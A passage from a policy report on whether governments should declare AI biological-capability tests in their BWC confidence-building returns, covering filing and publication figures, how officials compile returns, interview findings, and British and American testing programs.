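A limited search in October 2026 found no official statement on whether computational work counts as biological defense research. The search did not cover national returns, where a government may have explained its own practice.

The most closely related texts deal with other questions. UNIDIR (2026) published a panelist's recommendations on draft text that welcomes a set of biosecurity guidelines. The panelist observed that the guidelines are aimed mostly at laboratory scientists, and wanted the treaty's members to signal that biosecurity norms "must extend beyond the laboratory to the server room". This concerned codes of conduct, not declarations, but it lends the narrow reading a little support because the panelist thought AI professionals needed an explicit mention. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), a notice for an American event in Geneva,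 is about using AI to combat biological weapons and does not mention declaring tests of AI.

No court or committee has the job of ruling on what the form means. According to *BWC confidence-building measures*, the treaty's support unit has neither the resources nor the mandate to analyze what states submit. There is also no formal process for following up on unclear answers. The study's interviews suggest that the problem goes well beyond AI, because states differ over what qualifies as biodefense and translations of key terms vary. Governments can consult one another under Article V, but few delegations reported raising questions about submissions bilaterally.

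A review conference has the most authority to settle whether part 2 covers AI tests. It could record a shared understanding either way without redesigning any form, but even that would require consensus. The BWC Working Group could recommend such an understanding, since its mandate includes confidence-building and transparency. The prospects are poor, given the procedural deadlock that SIPRI describes at the 2025 meeting of states parties. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs could more easily add advice on AI to its guide, but the guide has no formal status.

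Common practice could settle much of the question in the meantime. If the few governments with serious testing programs all declared them in the same way, other states would come to expect such declarations, and officials in countries with new institutes would have examples to copy. Common practice would not bind a government that disagreed, and it would form slowly if states kept the relevant returns off the public website, because outside researchers could not compare them.

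A state can also explain in its return how it reads the form. It might say that it treats AI tests as biological defense research when a defense or security ministry commissions them or uses the results to plan defenses, and that it leaves out tests done only to make products safer. This would not settle the question for other states, but they would know what a blank answer from that state meant and could ask about a test that seemed to meet its rule.

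## What states have declared in practice

It is not known whether any state has declared an AI biological evaluation in its annual return. States keep most returns closed to the public, and a limited search in October 2026 did not obtain the text of any recent one. The returns would show whether governments already treat AI tests as biodefense. An official who files one decides, knowingly or not, what "other related research" includes, and a few consistent decisions would do much to settle the argument about the wording. There is better evidence about how many states file, how officials compile the returns, and what Britain and the United States tell the public about their tests.

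### How many states file and how many publish

Before 2021, no more than half of the states parties filed returns in any year. Participation has risen since. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024. Shearer and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), count 104 for 2023. They counted a country only once if it sent two versions, and this or late returns may explain the difference.

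The latest figure for 2025 is 108 returns by September 12, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit expected a record number by the end of the year. The October 2026 search found neither a final total for 2025 nor any count for 2026. The 2025 total is probably in the unit's annual report, which was available to the BWC Meeting of States Parties in December 2025.

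| Year of filing | Returns | Share of states parties | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 104 or 106 | About 56% | 31 |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% | No figure found |
| 2025 | 108 by September 12 | 57% | 35% of the 102 filed by mid-August |
| 2026 | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |

Much of the recent growth comes from states filing for the first time. The number of states that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025, and nine states sent their first return in 2025 alone. Daniel Feakes of the support unit gave these figures to the Working Group, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript. His unit had run 55 training events since 2022 for people from 145 states parties. He credited this outreach with much of the increase and warned that the gains could reverse if the voluntary contributions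 funding it stopped.

The newcomers probably matter little for AI, because few of them are likely to have an institute that tests advanced models. The governments that matter most here have mostly taken part for years. Russia, for instance, says it has done so every year since 1987. A record number of returns could therefore contain no information about AI tests.

Publication matters more, because outsiders can check only what states release. In 2023, 31 states made their returns public, a little under a third of those that filed, and the proportion was 35% in mid-August 2025. Some states may restrict their returns out of habit. People who work on the treaty told Shearer and colleagues that some governments chose to restrict their returns years ago and never revisited the decision, and that others may not know theirs are restricted. Several of these people wondered why the returns were kept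 secret, since the same governments routinely disclose similar or more sensitive facts elsewhere, such as in reports on how they keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

A state's public return may not be its whole return. In 2023, Belgium and the United States each sent a public version and a restricted version that only other governments can see. An AI test missing from the public American return could still be in the restricted one.

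Even governments have less access to the returns in practice than the rules allow. The electronic platform holds more than 2,300 returns going back to 1987, and by August 2025 it had over 440 registered users from 126 states parties. The other 63 states parties had no registered users. The platform can translate returns automatically, but when the support unit introduced this feature, it worked only for public returns because it relied on outside software. A government that wants to read a restricted return in Russian or Chinese may have to find its own translator. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating every return by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's annual budget.

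### How officials compile a return

Matthew Shearer and four colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held their 37 interviews between May 2023 and January 2024. They invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and 53 participants from 24 countries took part. They sorted what people said by theme and counted how often each theme came up, without judging who was right.

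The study drew mostly on governments that file returns regularly, which accounted for 17 of its 23 interviews with national delegations. Only two interviews were with states that had filed rarely or never. The list of named participants includes American, British, Canadian, Australian and Swiss officials but nobody from Russia or China. The study is good evidence of how conscientious officials prepare the returns, but weaker evidence of why others neglect them.

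Several delegations reportedly prepare their return by updating the previous year's, which could easily keep AI tests out. This saves a great deal of work, but it favors programs that were already on the form. Britain's AI institute, for example, dates from 2023. An official updating an older return line by line would find no entry for it, and might leave it out without consciously deciding to.

Officials also struggle to work out which programs count and whom to ask, since ministries, universities and companies may all do relevant work. In the poll at the late 2024 workshop, 42% of respondents had worked on returns for only one or two years, and about half said they needed guidance or significant help. Feakes added that many national contact points have no legal mandate or institutional authority to require information from other parts of government.

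Interviewees worried about deliberate omissions by certain states, but they also described unintentional ones, for instance by small offices that lack the time to check their work. Some doubted that states would disclose anything incriminating, or anything not already available by other means. If they are right, states are more likely to declare a published experiment, such as the Los Alamos trial, than a classified one, although other governments have more reason to ask about classified experiments.

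Some complaints about the forms apply especially to AI tests. Floor area and staff numbers are less informative than they were, because modern biotechnology lets a small laboratory do work that once required large-scale production. Some interviewees would prefer descriptions of research programs. A team that questions chatbots could provide one in a paragraph, even though it has no laboratory to measure.

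Interviewees said that even well-resourced governments read other states' returns selectively, concentrating on neighbors, partners, states with similar capabilities, or states they suspect of prohibited work. The most attentive foreign readers of an American return may therefore be officials who already distrust the United States. They would be quick to notice a missing program and less inclined than allied officials to accept an innocent explanation.

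The interviews support the argument that compiling a return makes a government examine its own work. Many delegations said they learned about their own country's laboratories, rules and contacts by gathering the information, and CBW Events notes that the task brings together ministries that do not routinely discuss the treaty with each other.

### What the interview study recommends

Shearer and colleagues recommend making returns easier to produce and more useful to read, and warn that extra questions could discourage states from filing. They would start by helping states file for the first time, because the first return takes the most work. Of 128 states that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 filed in at least half of the following years. That is encouraging, but states that chose to begin without much help may have been more committed than those that now need it.

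Proposals also include clearer instructions and a body to analyze states' returns. This body could be set up within the support unit, among the states parties or in a research organization, and could summarize each year's returns and record how they differ from earlier ones. Governments would then need a friendly way to ask about anything unclear, less formal than a consultation under Article V. Some delegations suggested that states could restrict the sensitive parts of a return and publish the rest.

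The annual record of changes might be the most useful of these proposals for AI. It would show when a new institute first appeared on a country's form, or that it was still missing three years after the government announced it. Clearer instructions would also help, but states would first need to agree on whether AI tests count. Several of the other proposals, including states publishing more of their own returns, don't require consensus.

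### The returns of seven countries

The United States, Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Japan and Switzerland would be sensible countries to check first. UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026), the official portal's page listing the returns, gives public access to those that governments have agreed to publish. The October 2026 search opened none of these seven countries' returns, so it provides no evidence about what they contain. Attempts to find the American and British returns failed for technical reasons, and an address for Australia's 2020 return led only to the portal's front page. The search did not cover the other four countries individually.

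| State | Year covered | Biodefense work declared | Does an AI evaluation appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2011 | Work by the defense, health and interior ministries | Not in the extracts in the UN guide, which predate such tests |
| Germany | 2025 | Not examined | Unknown |
| United States | 2025 | Not examined, in either a public or a restricted version | Unknown |
| United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan and Switzerland | 2025 | Not examined | Unknown |

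A reader checking these returns for an AI test should start with the sheet that describes each program as a whole, where the test could appear under the objectives, "other related research", the contracted work or the organization diagram. A missing facility sheet would prove little, because the threshold for filing one is vague. The names to look for are the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in the British return, and the Commerce Department, CAISI and Los Alamos in the American one.

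A search for the words "artificial intelligence" could miss relevant tests or turn up unrelated work. Governments increasingly use AI for defense, which is different from testing whether it could help an attacker. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report the UK government published in July, gives examples of defensive use. The UK Health Security Agency has set up AI tools to examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to people. A Cambridge team developed what the government calls the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. If a biodefense program did similar work, an official could enter it under detection or prophylaxis, and a reader who searched for "AI" might wrongly conclude that the country had declared its tests of chatbots.

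Other terms have the same problem. The British progress report also describes a planned "red-teaming project", but it is meant to improve the security of pathogens and toxins, and the description does not mention AI. "Computational modeling" in a return might refer to the spread of a disease or an aerosol. "Threat characterization" could include AI tests without naming them, so a reader would have to ask whether it did. The reader needs to know what the researchers wanted to find out. AI was a tool if they used a model to design a vaccine, but a possible threat if they were testing whether it could help someone make a weapon. A laboratory that tested a protein-design model for potential misuse before using it to design vaccines would be treating AI as both a tool and a possible threat.

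### What Britain and the United States publish elsewhere

Britain is fairly open about its tests. The AI Security Institute has published scores and trial results, and the UK government's progress report lists the institute's December 2025 trends report among the year's achievements. The government also promises a second trends report that will "further assess the capabilities of frontier AI models in biology" and help officials develop policy on the risks where AI and biology meet.

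That promise affects whether the form covers the tests, because it shows that the UK government wants to use the results for more than fixing products. But "policy development" might mean regulating companies rather than choosing vaccines or detectors, and the government is considering legislation on AI-enabled biological risks. The minister's language in the foreword is closer to that of defense. He promises to speed up work on "our defences against AI-assisted biological threats", but he is describing a plan for biosurveillance, not the institute's tests.

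The progress report's structure also suggests that Britain treats the institute's work as separate from the treaty. The institute's work appears under a goal about responsible innovation, which the science and technology department leads. The treaty appears under the next goal, preventing the development and use of biological weapons, which belongs to the government's center for counter-proliferation and arms control. Britain does not list the institute's tests under that second goal. It does say that it gave papers on AI risks and biosurveillance to the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, and that it gave states parties an informal paper on how advances in the life sciences should shape the treaty's scientific advice.

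British officials discuss AI risks with other governments as a matter of weapons control. They have also promised to fund projects that help other countries submit more and better CBM returns. If Britain's own return omits its AI tests, a state helped by those projects could reasonably ask why.

There is less to compare for the United States. The announcement of CAISI's evaluations did not mention biology, so the clearest public evidence of testing is still the Los Alamos trial. If an American return omitted that trial, other states could point to the published work. They would find it harder to identify an omitted CAISI test, because they would first have to show that it took place.

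An entry in the return adds information even when a government has already published the test. Britain's trends report mainly covers what the models can do, while the form covers who paid for the work, how much they spent, which contractors took part and how many of the staff were military. A foreign analyst trying to judge the purpose of the work would probably care more about those details than about a model's score on a biology exam.

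### Why a published test might be missing

If the British return for 2025 did not mention the AI Security Institute, a reader could not tell why from the omission alone. The official who prepared it might have read the form narrowly and concluded that testing a company's product is not biological defense research, which would be a defensible decision. But an official who had never heard of the tests would also have left them out. A note in the return or an internal record of legal advice would be good evidence that the omission was deliberate.

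Poor contact between ministries would be just as plausible an explanation for many countries, since contact points say they lack authority, but it is harder to assume for Britain and the United States. Whoever compiled the British progress report had information about both the AI institute and the treaty. The United States offers to help other countries coordinate their agencies when they prepare returns, so it presumably knows how to do this itself. But neither fact shows that anyone asked the AI testers for an entry. The official might also have copied last year's form without making any decision about the tests.

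Caution could explain why a government left a list of pathogens or a classified test out of its declaration, but it would not explain leaving out a British institute that publishes its results, unless the government was worried about listing the institute as part of a biodefense program. An American official might have put sensitive work in a restricted version of the declaration and left it out of the public one. Only another government could check this by comparing the two versions.

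Without seeing the returns, there is no reason to prefer any of these explanations, or even to assume that the tests were left out. Outside researchers can start with the public returns. Diplomats from any state party who have a login could check the restricted ones and find out in an afternoon whether Britain or the United States has declared its tests, but they would have to ask why any tests were omitted.
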